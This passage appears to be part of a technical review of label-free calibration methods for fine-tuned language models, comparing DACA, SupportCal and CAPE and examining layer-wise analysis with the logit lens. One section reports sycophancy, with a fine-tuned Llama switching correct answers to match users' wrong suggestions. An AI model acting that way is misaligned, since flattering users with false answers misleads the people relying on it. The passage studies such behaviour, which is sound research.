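The MMLU results look worse than the others, but much of the remaining error may be noise. Across eleven models, uncorrected ECE ranged from 12.9 to 24.9 points, and DACA reduced it to between 7.8 and 9.9. Temperature scaling with labels did no better, at 8.3 to 9.7. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 test questions. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 answers evenly over five bins between 50% and 90%, each bin would hold 20 answers, and chance alone would produce an ECE of seven or eight points. Averaging over subjects does not remove this error, because ECE counts every gap as positive. The paper's MMLU tables therefore show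 that DACA removes a lot of over-confidence, but they are too noisy to establish whether the corrected models are still off by a few points.

ECE can also be low when a small group of answers has a large calibration error. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MedMCQA, the largest gap in any bin was still 33.5 points after correction. The ECE was only 1.7, so that bin held at most about 5% of the answers.

Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to the three stages of Tülu 3 on MedMCQA. ECE fell from 14.9 to 4.6 points for the version with supervised fine-tuning only, from 25.1 to 5.4 with DPO added, and from 25.2 to 6.0 with reinforcement learning on top. One temperature per stage therefore removed nearly all of the extra miscalibration from preference training. Differences also shrank among three models that other developers had made from Llama-3-8B by different methods, which started at 16.2, 17.0 and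 23.3 points and all ended near 7. One would expect this if the remaining error depends mainly on the reference, which these three models share, and hardly at all on how over-confident the fine-tuned model was.

### Later tests by other papers

At least three later papers include DACA as a baseline. All three propose competing methods, so their authors had less reason to make DACA perform well, but they tested it on many more models and tasks.

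*SupportCal* reports the largest rerun of DACA, which lowered mean ECE from 31.9 to 6.7 points over twelve models on MedMCQA and from 26.4 to 7.8 over seven models on MathQA. Results varied widely. Yi-1.5-9B ended at 2.7 points on MedMCQA but 19.8 on MathQA. When classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative, six models still had a mean ECE of 16.6 points after correction.

The same rerun includes CAPE, a method that needs neither labels nor a reference model. It asks each question several times with the options in a different order and averages the probabilities. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, CAPE had a higher ECE than DACA for all eleven models on MMLU. In *SupportCal*, CAPE was much worse than DACA on MedMCQA, with a mean ECE of 18.0, but slightly better on MathQA, with a mean of 7.5 and a lower ECE for four of the seven models.

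In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, DACA cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 25.3 to 4.5 points, but Qwen3-8B's only from 12.7 to 9.9. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it barely changed Ministral-3-8B's ECE, which fell from 16.9 to 16.7. That model's reference was itself poorly calibrated on these questions, with an ECE of 13.5, so matching its confidence could improve calibration only a little.

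The paper on dual alignment, whose first author, Luo, also led the work on DACA, reports modest gains from DACA for some models on MMLU. ECE fell from 10.8 to 7.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.8 to 16.8 for Gemma-3-27B. For Gemma, a temperature fitted with labels reached 5.2, so a much better temperature existed than the one DACA found from the agreement questions.

The reruns confirm that DACA usually reduces over-confidence by a lot. They do not support the impression from the original MedMCQA and MathQA tables that an ECE of two to six points is normal.

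### Free-form answers

When a model answers in its own words, it has no lettered options on which to compare two distributions, so Luo and colleagues use a method called P(True). The fine-tuned model first writes its answer. They then use a second prompt to ask, as a yes-or-no question, whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" as the confidence.

DACA can treat "Yes" and "No" as two options. The models agree if both give "Yes" the higher probability or both give "No" the higher probability, and the fit uses only the answers on which they agree. Luo and colleagues do not say whose answer the reference model evaluates, but the comparison only makes sense if both models evaluate the fine-tuned model's answer.

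They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Qwen2.5-32B was the reference for all the Qwen models and Llama-3-70B for both Llama models. Besides ECE, they report the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

| Fine-tuned model | ECE, uncorrected (points) | ECE with DACA (points) | Brier, uncorrected | Brier with DACA |
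|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.9 | 6.2 | 0.348 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 47.2 | 25.4 | 0.479 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 31.0 | 5.2 | 0.359 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.2 | 17.5 | 0.464 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.6 | 11.2 | 0.391 | 0.271 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 42.5 | 17.0 | 0.430 | 0.278 |

Luo and colleagues highlight the drop from 31.0 to 5.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. But all six corrected models have worse Brier scores than a model that gave every answer a confidence of 50%, which would score exactly 0.25 whatever its accuracy. The corrected Qwen2.5-32B is also slightly worse on the average −log of the probability given to the true outcome, with 0.698 compared with 0.693 for a constant 50%.

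The ECE is most likely low because the fit flattened the verdicts to around 50% and about half of the answers were right. The correction removed a lot of false certainty, but it could not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, because with only two options, dividing the logits by a temperature leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that DACA gives useful confidence for free-form answers, and four of the six models remain badly calibrated even by ECE.

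### Does agreement make the reference trustworthy?

Luo and colleagues justify the filter on the grounds that the reference's confidence is a trustworthy proxy for correctness on questions where the two models agree. This is clearly right in part, since the reference's confidence at least refers to the answer that the fine-tuned model will give.

A calibrated reference need not be calibrated on the agreement questions alone. Kong and colleagues call a reference calibrated if, among all the questions on which it reports the same probabilities, the right answers occur with those probabilities. This definition averages over agreements and disagreements together. The argument below follows from that definition; Luo and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

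In the earlier invented example, the reference model was right on 40% of the questions to which it gave 40% confidence. The two models agreed on half of those questions, and the reference was right on 65% of that half and 15% of the other. If we keep only the questions where the models agree, the reference's confidence is therefore 25 points too low.

More generally, let c be a confidence level of a calibrated reference and d the share of disagreements among the questions at that level. Its accuracy at that level is c, so

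c = (1 − d) · accuracy on agreements + d · accuracy on disagreements

and therefore

accuracy on agreements − c = d · (accuracy on agreements − accuracy on disagreements)

where both accuracies are the reference's. In the example this is 0.5 × (65 − 15) = 25 points. The gap is positive whenever the reference is right more often with the fine-tuned model's agreement than without it. This will usually be so if the fine-tuned model is reasonably accurate, because on a disagreement the reference can only be right if the fine-tuned model is wrong. Agreement is itself evidence that the answer is right, and the reference's confidence does not take that evidence into account.

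To see the effect on the fitted temperature, keep the earlier case in which the models agree on 75% of the questions, but let a few of the disagreements fall among the questions to which the reference gives 80%. Its average confidence can then be 65% on agreements and 45% on disagreements, which still averages to 60%, its overall accuracy. If all the fine-tuned model's logits have the form (4, 0, 0, 0), DACA fits a temperature of 2.33 and gives every answer a confidence of 65%:

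| | Agreements (75% of questions) | Disagreements (25%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's mean confidence | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Reference's accuracy | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned model's accuracy | 75% | 55% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model's confidence after DACA | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The fine-tuned model is ten points under-confident on questions where the two models agree, because the filter biases the target downwards. Where they disagree, it is ten points over-confident, because the questions are harder and the temperature does not account for that. Overall it is five points under-confident. Fitting on every question would do worse, giving a confidence of about 54% if the reference assigned 20% to the fine-tuned model's answers on disagreements. So DACA can be an improvement even when its premise is false.

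How over-confident the fine-tuned model remains on questions where the two models disagree depends on its logits. If its logits on those questions were (3, 0, 0, 0), its uncorrected confidence would be 87% instead of 95%, and the same temperature would lower it to the correct 55%. The problem is worst when fine-tuning has made the model almost equally confident on every question.

Real reference models also make errors. If a reference is somewhat over-confident, this can cancel the filter's downward bias, and the result may be better calibrated than either error alone would suggest. The filter's bias is small when the two models rarely disagree, which is probably the case where the reference is very confident.

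The published ECE figures for DACA don't show how large these effects are. They pool all test questions, so under-confidence on agreements and over-confidence on disagreements partly cancel within each bin. In the table above, the ECE would be only five points even though both groups are off by ten points. Comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each group would test this directly, and it requires labels but no new method.

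*SupportCal* provides some indirect evidence that fitting the temperature only on agreements can leave a model over-confident. Putting about half of the disagreements back into the fit lowered the average ECE. Because disagreements usually raise the temperature, the agreement-only temperature was probably too low for the models in that study. The fine-tuned model in the invented case would also remain over-confident if it were right on fewer than 35% of the disagreements, because its overall accuracy would then fall below 65%.

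### The limitations that the authors acknowledge

Luo and colleagues name two drawbacks of their method. It requires also running the pre-trained model, which takes a modest amount of extra computing, and the filter leaves fewer questions for the fit. They consider having fewer questions acceptable because unlabelled questions are plentiful.

Collecting more questions is a fair answer to the problem of sample size. At the median disagreement rates in *SupportCal*, DACA would still use roughly 71% of the questions on MedMCQA and 53% on MathQA. But a larger sample only makes the fitted temperature less noisy. The agreements would still not be representative of the questions the model will face in use, which include the harder ones that the filter removed. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work could learn from the disagreements too.

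## Giving disagreements partial weight

DACA leaves out the disagreement questions when it fits the temperature, but still applies that temperature to them. At the median disagreement rates in *SupportCal*, the fit excludes 28.9% of the questions on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. Luo and colleagues also call the filter data-inefficient in their 2026 paper on dual alignment.

SupportCal adds the disagreements back into the fit and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly several pre-trained models support the fine-tuned model's answer.

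### Returning the disagreements step by step

Luo, Lin and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DACA, began with a diagnostic experiment. They fitted the temperature on the agreement questions alone, then refitted it as they added back a growing fraction of the disagreements at full weight. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, the average ECE fell until roughly 40 to 60% of the disagreements were included, then rose.

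An invented case reproduces this curve. In this case, the fine-tuned model always gives its chosen option a logit of 4 and the other three options 0. The two models agree on 75% of the questions. The reference model assigns the fine-tuned model's answer a probability of 70% when they agree and 10% when they disagree. The fine-tuned model is right on 70% of the agreements and 35% of the disagreements, so its overall accuracy is about 61%.

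| Disagreements returned | Fitted confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | +8.8 |
| 25% | 65.4% | +4.1 |
| 50% | 61.4% | +0.2 |
| 75% | 58.0% | −3.3 |
| 100% | 55.0% | −6.3 |

The disagreements in this example are all alike, so differences in their usefulness can't explain the curve. The curve arises because using only the agreements gives a temperature that is too low, while using the full set gives one that is too high. Giving every disagreement a weight of 0.5 would work exactly as well as adding half of them back. The diagnostic is good evidence that disagreements should have some influence. Luo, Lin and colleagues also take it as a reason to weight each question differently, but that does not follow.

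When they repeated the experiment with their own weights, ECE kept falling until all the disagreements had been added back. This too is weaker evidence than it seems. Their weights average somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4 on these two datasets, so all the weighted disagreements count for about as much as 20 to 40% of them at full weight, a range where ECE was still falling in the original experiment. A constant weight of 0.3 might have worked equally well, but they did not test one.

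### How the weights work

The basic quantity is relative support. If a is the fine-tuned model's answer, a pre-trained model r supports it by

u_r = p_r(a) / maxₖ p_r(k)

This is 1 if r prefers the same answer and close to 0 if r strongly prefers another. The method then has five steps:

1. On each disagreement question, compute the relative support u from the fine-tuned model's own reference.
2. Compute the relative support from other pre-trained models of similar size.
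3. Select the M models (one, two or four in the experiments) whose support, averaged over all disagreements, is highest. Their mean support on a question is its corroboration, c.
4. Give each disagreement the weight w = u · c and each agreement a weight of 1.
5. Find the temperature that minimises the weighted average of the KL divergences, Σₙ wₙ KL(pₙ ‖ softmax(zₙ / τ)) / Σₙ wₙ.

The extra models affect only the weights. The target p is still the distribution of the fine-tuned model's own reference.

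Corroboration is included because relative support can be high for two reasons. The reference model may rate two good answers almost equally, or it may have little information about which answer is right. In the second case, it might give four options 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, and every option would have a relative support of about 0.79 or higher.

If the reference gives the fine-tuned model's answer 35% and its own answer 45%, the relative support is 0.78, and with a corroboration of 0.6 the weight is about 0.47. If it instead gives them 5% and 85%, the relative support is 0.06, and with a corroboration of 0.3 the weight is about 0.02.

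If the 35% question is added to three agreement questions with a reference confidence of 70%, again with logits of (4, 0, 0, 0), it lowers the fitted confidence from 70% to 61% at full weight, but only to 65% at a weight of 0.47. Adding the 5% question instead would raise the temperature more at full weight, lowering the fitted confidence to 54%, but at a weight of 0.02 it hardly changes the fit.

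The separation is milder in real data. On MedMCQA, disagreements with a negative margin m, which on their own would send the temperature to infinity, received a mean weight of 0.24, compared with 0.37 for those with a positive margin. On MathQA, the means were 0.19 and 0.32.

The weights also jump where disagreement begins. A question has a weight of 1 if the reference gives the fine-tuned model's answer slightly more probability than any other, but the weight drops to about c if another answer is slightly more probable, even though the reference's probabilities have barely changed.

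A more serious difficulty is that corroboration can lower confidence when it should raise it. An answer is more likely to be right when other models support it, but in SupportCal their support gives more weight to a question whose target is still the reference's low probability. If the corroboration in the 35% example rose from 0.6 to 1, the fitted confidence would fall from 65% to 63%. And when every pre-trained model rejects an answer, which suggests that the fine-tuned model is wrong, the question gets almost no weight. The weights limit how far disagreements can raise the temperature, but they don't estimate how often the fine-tuned model is right.

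### Results

Luo, Lin and colleagues fitted the temperature for every model on 30% of the questions and tested it on the other 70%, with five random splits. They also tried the method on the tweet sentiment task.

| Task | Fine-tuned models | Mean ECE with DACA (points) | Mean ECE with SupportCal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 6.65 | 5.07 (M = 2), 5.11 (M = 4) |
| MathQA | 7 | 7.79 | 5.70 (M = 1), 5.71 (M = 2) |
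| Tweet sentiment | 6 | 16.59 | 15.06 (M = 2), 15.16 (M = 4) |

SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA for every model at every setting except Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA with M = 2, where its ECE was 0.03 points higher. That difference and the 0.03-point improvement for the same model with M = 1 are both far smaller than the standard error of about 0.4.

The improvement is consistent but small compared with DACA's, which had already reduced ECE by 25 points on MedMCQA and 19 on MathQA. Much of the additional gain also comes from a few models. Gemma-3-4B, whose ECE fell from 9.2 to 2.9, accounts for a third of it on MedMCQA, and Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3, accounts for more than half on MathQA. Without these two models, the average gains are 1.2 and 1.0 points. The consistency is little evidence for the particular weights, because any rule that raised the temperature slightly would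 help all the models that DACA leaves over-confident.

CAPE, which averages over different orders of the options, still did better than SupportCal for three of the seven models on MathQA. Its ECE was 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 7.4 for SupportCal, and 1.8 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.1. The paper does not include temperature scaling with labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a single temperature could remove.

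Differences in set-up can also affect ECE more than the choice of method does. In the original MathQA tests by Luo and colleagues, DACA gave Qwen2.5-14B and 32B much lower ECEs than either method did in the later paper. The two papers' uncorrected ECEs for these models also differed.

### Does corroboration identify the useful disagreements?

An appendix to *SupportCal* compares the full method with a version that uses only the relative support of the fine-tuned model's own reference. ECEs are in points, and SupportCal's are for the smaller M on each task:

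| Task | Fine-tuned model | DACA | Own reference's support only | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| MedMCQA | Yi-1.5-9B | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| MathQA | Llama-3-8B | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.1 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

Without corroboration, the weighting did worse than discarding all the disagreements. Luo, Lin and colleagues picked these five models to illustrate that problem, so the table does not show how common it is. The table also does not show why it occurs. Corroboration is never above 1, so multiplying by it shrinks the weights, which alone would lower the temperature. Multiplying the relative support by a constant equal to the average corroboration would separate the effect of smaller weights from that of corroboration itself.

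Independent evidence suggests that a second model can help spot errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this separated right from wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when a model kept giving the same answer, other models disagreed more if that answer was wrong.

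The signal fails when the models have the same gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana used only checkers that were at least as accurate as the model they checked. SupportCal uses pre-trained models to judge a fine-tuned one, which may well be more accurate than they are.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second, larger leaderboard, models made more similar errors if they were close in size, came from the same developer or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across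 developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens corroboration. Suppose the fine-tuned model is right on 40% of the disagreements, and another model is independently right 60% of the time. If wrong answers coincided only by chance, the other model's agreement would raise the probability that the fine-tuned model's answer is right from 40% to 75%. If they coincided at the rate Kim and colleagues measured, the probability would rise only to 63%.

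SupportCal's way of choosing extra models does not avoid this. It groups candidates by size, and the groups include close relatives of the fine-tuned model, such as the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. From each group it takes the models that most support the fine-tuned model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. This can even favour models that are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a model that gave every option the same probability would have a relative support of 1 for each.

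Selecting candidates seems to have made little difference. The five fine-tuned models with 12 to 34 billion parameters had only four candidates each, so with M = 4 the method used all of them. Their mean ECE on MedMCQA was 5.32 points, compared with 5.26 when the method chose the two most supportive candidates and 6.41 with DACA.

### Using disagreements without weights

Kong and colleagues avoid choosing weights. Their method keeps every question and looks for contradictions between the two models' probabilities. In their example, one model gives an event a probability of 10% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A calibrated reference gives 50% in every case, so the event must happen half the time, and the first model's average is ten percentage points too low.

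The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. If it measures the change by squared differences, the probabilities become 20% and 80%. This lowers the average squared error by 0.01 however the events are split between the two halves, provided that the reference is calibrated. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can change the model's answers. But it can only use contradictions that appear in the joint pattern of the two models' probabilities. If both models could be calibrated at once, no correction is guaranteed to help.

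## When the two models reach their answers by different processes

The methods so far compare only the two models' final probabilities, so we can use them to tell whether the models agree but not why. The reason matters because confidence describes the strength of the evidence behind an answer, meaning whatever in the model's weights and prompt favours that answer over the others. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives its answer 70%. That figure also suits the fine-tuned model's answer if both models rely on the same evidence, but it doesn't account for anything the fine-tuned model has learned that the reference hasn't. Similarly, a doctor who has seen the X-ray has no reason to adopt the confidence of a colleague who has only heard the symptoms, even if that colleague is well calibrated.

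### The four cases

Two models can reach the same answer by the same process or by different ones. They can also reach different answers, either because the top answers were nearly tied or because fine-tuning changed the model's knowledge or biases. The table gives one question for each of the first three cases and two for the last, because new knowledge and a learned bias should be treated in opposite ways. The percentages are invented. In every row, the fine-tuned model assigns its answer a probability of 94.8% before correction, and the copied confidence is the reference model's probability for that same answer.

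| Case | Question | Copied confidence | Such answers right | Copied confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same route | What is the capital of Australia? | 70% | 70% | about right |
| Same answer, different routes | Which enzyme does the drug allopurinol inhibit? | 35% | 95% | too low |
| Different answers, near-tie | Which planet has the most known moons? | 44% | 45% | about right |
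| Different answers, changed knowledge | Which country has the most people? | 10% | 90% | too low |
| Different answers, learned bias | Which element has atomic number 2? (The user has suggested hydrogen.) | 10% | 10% | about right |

Both models learned about Canberra from the same pre-training text. Fine-tuning added no knowledge about Australia and only raised the probability of the answer, so the reference model's 70% is still a suitable confidence for the fine-tuned model.

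On the allopurinol question, the reference model has learned just enough pharmacology to rank the right enzyme, xanthine oxidase, first. The fine-tuned model has since learned the answer by training on medical questions, but the 35% confidence it copies reflects the reference model's guess. DACA keeps this question because the two models agree, and including it raises the temperature applied to all the others.

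In the reverse case, the reference model may use relevant knowledge to answer a question while the fine-tuned model reaches the same answer by a shortcut, such as picking the longest option. The reference model's confidence still fits on that question because the answer is the same and just as likely to be right. The shortcut causes problems on other questions, where it leads to a wrong option and the shared temperature gives that option the same confidence.

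The planet with the most known moons has changed between Jupiter and Saturn as astronomers found more, so texts from different years disagree. The reference model gives Jupiter 46% and Saturn 44%, and a slight shift during fine-tuning changes the answer to Saturn. If that shift reflects no new evidence, Saturn is about as likely to be right as before. DACA discards this question, although the reference model's probability for Saturn is a good estimate of whether that answer is right. SupportCal would start from a relative support of 0.96 and give it a high weight if other pre-trained models agreed.

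India overtook China in population in 2023. A reference model trained mostly on older text puts the probability that India is the most populous country at 10%, while the fine-tuned model has trained on newer text and is usually right on such questions. Other pre-trained models as old as the reference would also give India a low probability, because they were trained on the same older text.

The hydrogen answer comes from sycophancy, a well-documented bias toward agreeing with the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions that it could answer reliably. On 32.8% of them, the model switched its answer in response to at least one wrong suggestion from the user. If the reference model resists the suggestion, its low probability for hydrogen is appropriate. DACA would leave the question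 out of the fit and then give hydrogen the same confidence as any other answer, perhaps 70%.

The reference model assigns the India and hydrogen answers a probability of 10% each, and the fine-tuned model assigns them 94.8% each. So no rule that uses only these two models' output probabilities can assign 90% to one answer and 10% to the other.

### When only one model reasons first

Many fine-tuned models now write out their reasoning before they answer, while the methods for borrowing confidence require the reference model to answer immediately. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The reference model, answering without any working, gives 408 a probability of 30%. The fine-tuned model works through the steps and is right on 97% of such questions. Copying the 30% would make the fine-tuned model severely under-confident.

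The reasoning model's own final probability isn't a good guide either. Its reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it, so a probability near 100% may show only that the model can repeat its conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns the model's ability to solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether this particular answer is right.

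Letting the reference reason too would not necessarily help. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. When pre-trained models reasoned through grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the next, so the models were under-confident. Fine-tuned models that reasoned were under-confident on the same problems and over-confident on a set of mostly harder ones.

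Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether reasoning improves calibration, partly because they measure different kinds of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found both results in models that take images as well as text. When confidence was measured as the answer's probability, reasoning made ECE worse in most settings, raising it from 4.7 to 20.0 points for InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures. But ECE improved in all sixteen comparisons when confidence was measured as agreement between repeated samples.

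Confidence that a model states in words is a third kind. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts. More than 80% of the non-reasoning Qwen2.5's answers fell in two confidence bins, around 85% and 95%.

More reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more over-confident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same trend, especially where deeper reasoning did not raise accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found it in small models on questions with built-in traps, but warns against generalising from that result. Reasoning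 could both help and harm calibration if some reasoning brings out a model's uncertainty and further reasoning mostly suppresses it, but none of these comparisons tests that directly.

Whether borrowed confidence is too high or too low therefore depends on the task and on the kind of confidence. There is no clear reason to expect a temperature fitted to immediate answers to be right for answers that follow a page of reasoning.

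### Reading an answer off each layer

Even when both models answer immediately, they may use different processes. Researchers look for such differences by comparing the models layer by layer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer adds its result to a long vector called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to obtain the logits.

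The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, then

zₗ = W_U hₗ

gives the logits that the model would produce if it stopped there. Restricting the softmax to the four letters, as before, gives an answer distribution for each layer.

Llama models also rescale the hidden state before the multiplication. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its version of the lens, but the formula in the dual-alignment paper by Luo and colleagues omits it. If the code used by Luo and colleagues also omitted it, their distributions would be too sharp at some layers and too flat at others.

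To compare the two models at a layer, Luo and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and never infinite. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Writing dₗ for the divergence at layer l, the peak divergence layer is the one with the largest rise from the layer before:

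l* = argmaxₗ (dₗ − dₗ₋₁)

If the divergences over six layers were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.35, 0.58 and 0.63, the peak divergence layer would be the fourth, where the divergence rises most, by 0.33. Luo and colleagues describe the peak divergence layer as the earliest layer at which fine-tuning changes the course of inference, but the largest rise need not be the earliest. The formula also gives a layer for every question, even when the two models hardly differ.

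### Confidence drift and process drift

Luo and colleagues, writing in January 2026, compared the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. In the early layers the divergence was negligible on all questions. On agreement questions it stayed small to the end. On disagreement questions it rose sharply at an intermediate layer. They use this pattern to distinguish two effects of fine-tuning:

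- Confidence drift is a rise in final confidence while the layer-by-layer predictions stay close to the reference's. They find it on agreement questions.
- Process drift is a change in the layer-by-layer predictions themselves, so that the two models part ways before the output. They find it on disagreement questions.

If this is right, copying the reference's confidence suits the first kind of question but not the second, and Luo and colleagues build a correction that treats the two separately. The layer evidence is a single plot of averages for one pair of models. Their definitions of each drift also depend on whether the final answers match. They therefore don't cover the allopurinol question, where the models agree for different reasons, and the near-tie about moons would count as process drift.

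### From layers to process

Part of this result was guaranteed. Two models that give different answers have different distributions at the last layer. So if the divergence starts near zero, it must rise somewhere, and its changes across the layers must add up to the divergence at the output.

The size of that final divergence is a poor indicator of whether the two models reach their answers by different processes. The fine-tuned model's confidence is 94.8% on every question in the earlier table. On the two questions with the largest divergence, the reference model gives its own choice 70%.

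| Question | Same answer? | Jensen–Shannon divergence at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | yes | 0.08 |
| Allopurinol | yes | 0.32 |
| Planet with the most moons | no | 0.27 |
| Most populous country | no | 0.63 |
| Atomic number 2 | no | 0.63 |

The models diverge more on the allopurinol question than on the near-tie, although they agree on the allopurinol answer. The value would also be 0.32 if fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about allopurinol and had only made it more confident in a guess. New knowledge about India and a bias towards hydrogen also produce identical values.

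Averaging can hide differences between agreement questions. If one in ten had a divergence of 0.4 at some layer and the rest had 0.02, the average would be below 0.06, and the curve would look flat next to the curve for disagreement questions.

Some evidence suggests that models can give the same answer for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about a passage and deleted one sentence at a time to see which deletions shifted the answer. Between pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers' log-odds and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. But most of that gap arises because the models agree on which questions to answer yes. On questions both models answered correctly, the deletion effects matched better than the log-odds, at about 0.5 compared with 0.2. Most of the models were also unrelated, and two closely related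 70-billion-parameter Llama models reached 0.83 for the deletion effects. A model and its own fine-tuned version may well be as similar.

The sharpness of the rise on disagreements is more informative, since the divergence could have grown gradually. But Chen and colleagues provide a simpler explanation than the models starting to differ at that layer. They applied the lens to the same fine-tuned Llama on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. All four options stayed near 25% up to layer 16, and the chosen answer's probability rose sharply from layer 17. If the reference model behaves the same way, the two distributions are almost equal before layer 17 even if the models are already processing the question differently. A sharp rise at about that depth could then mark where answers become readable as letters, and the models might have diverged well before it.

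Chen and colleagues show that such hidden differences exist. They ran the model with and without a misleading suggestion from the user, then copied the hidden state at the final position from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, one layer at a time. The right answer began to return when they replaced the state at about layer 12, so the suggestion had reached that position several layers before the lens could show its effect on the answer. The experiment compares two prompts in one model, but the lens has the same limitation when comparing two models.

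### How reliable the logit lens is

The logit lens assumes that a hidden state from partway through the network is already in the format the output step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In early layers this is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input word. In GPT-Neo, the lens favoured certain words until the end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found the lens's top predictions unreliable in early layers, because rare words dominated them.

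The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a small translation step for each layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on a 12-layer model by how often their top prediction was the actual next word. In the first layer, the logit lens was right 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. Halfway through the model, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and at the last layer they were equal. So the hidden states contained usable information that the logit lens missed, and small divergences in early layers are weak evidence that two models work the same way.

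Even an accurate reading of the layers would not show how the model reaches its answer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks first. The layers also reveal little about whether the answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to measure how late a model's answer settled. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

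The prompt can also cause differences between the models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning added 13.1 points to ECE on average and chat formatting added another 2.7. If only the fine-tuned model received that formatting, some of the divergence between layers would come from the prompt, not the changed weights. The prompts Luo and colleagues print contain no chat formatting.

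### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Experiments that intervene in the hidden states give better evidence about process than the lens does. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, had models judge simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced the hidden states for a false statement, one at a time, with those for a true one, and recorded which replacements moved the verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for the pre-trained and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. For simple facts, then, the fine-tuned model seems to rely on hidden states in the same places as its reference, as the Canberra case assumes.

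Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the two models. States from the pre-trained model almost always worked in the fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. The allopurinol and India cases require something like this. The failures could also mean that fine-tuning stores familiar facts in a form that the pre-trained model can't use.

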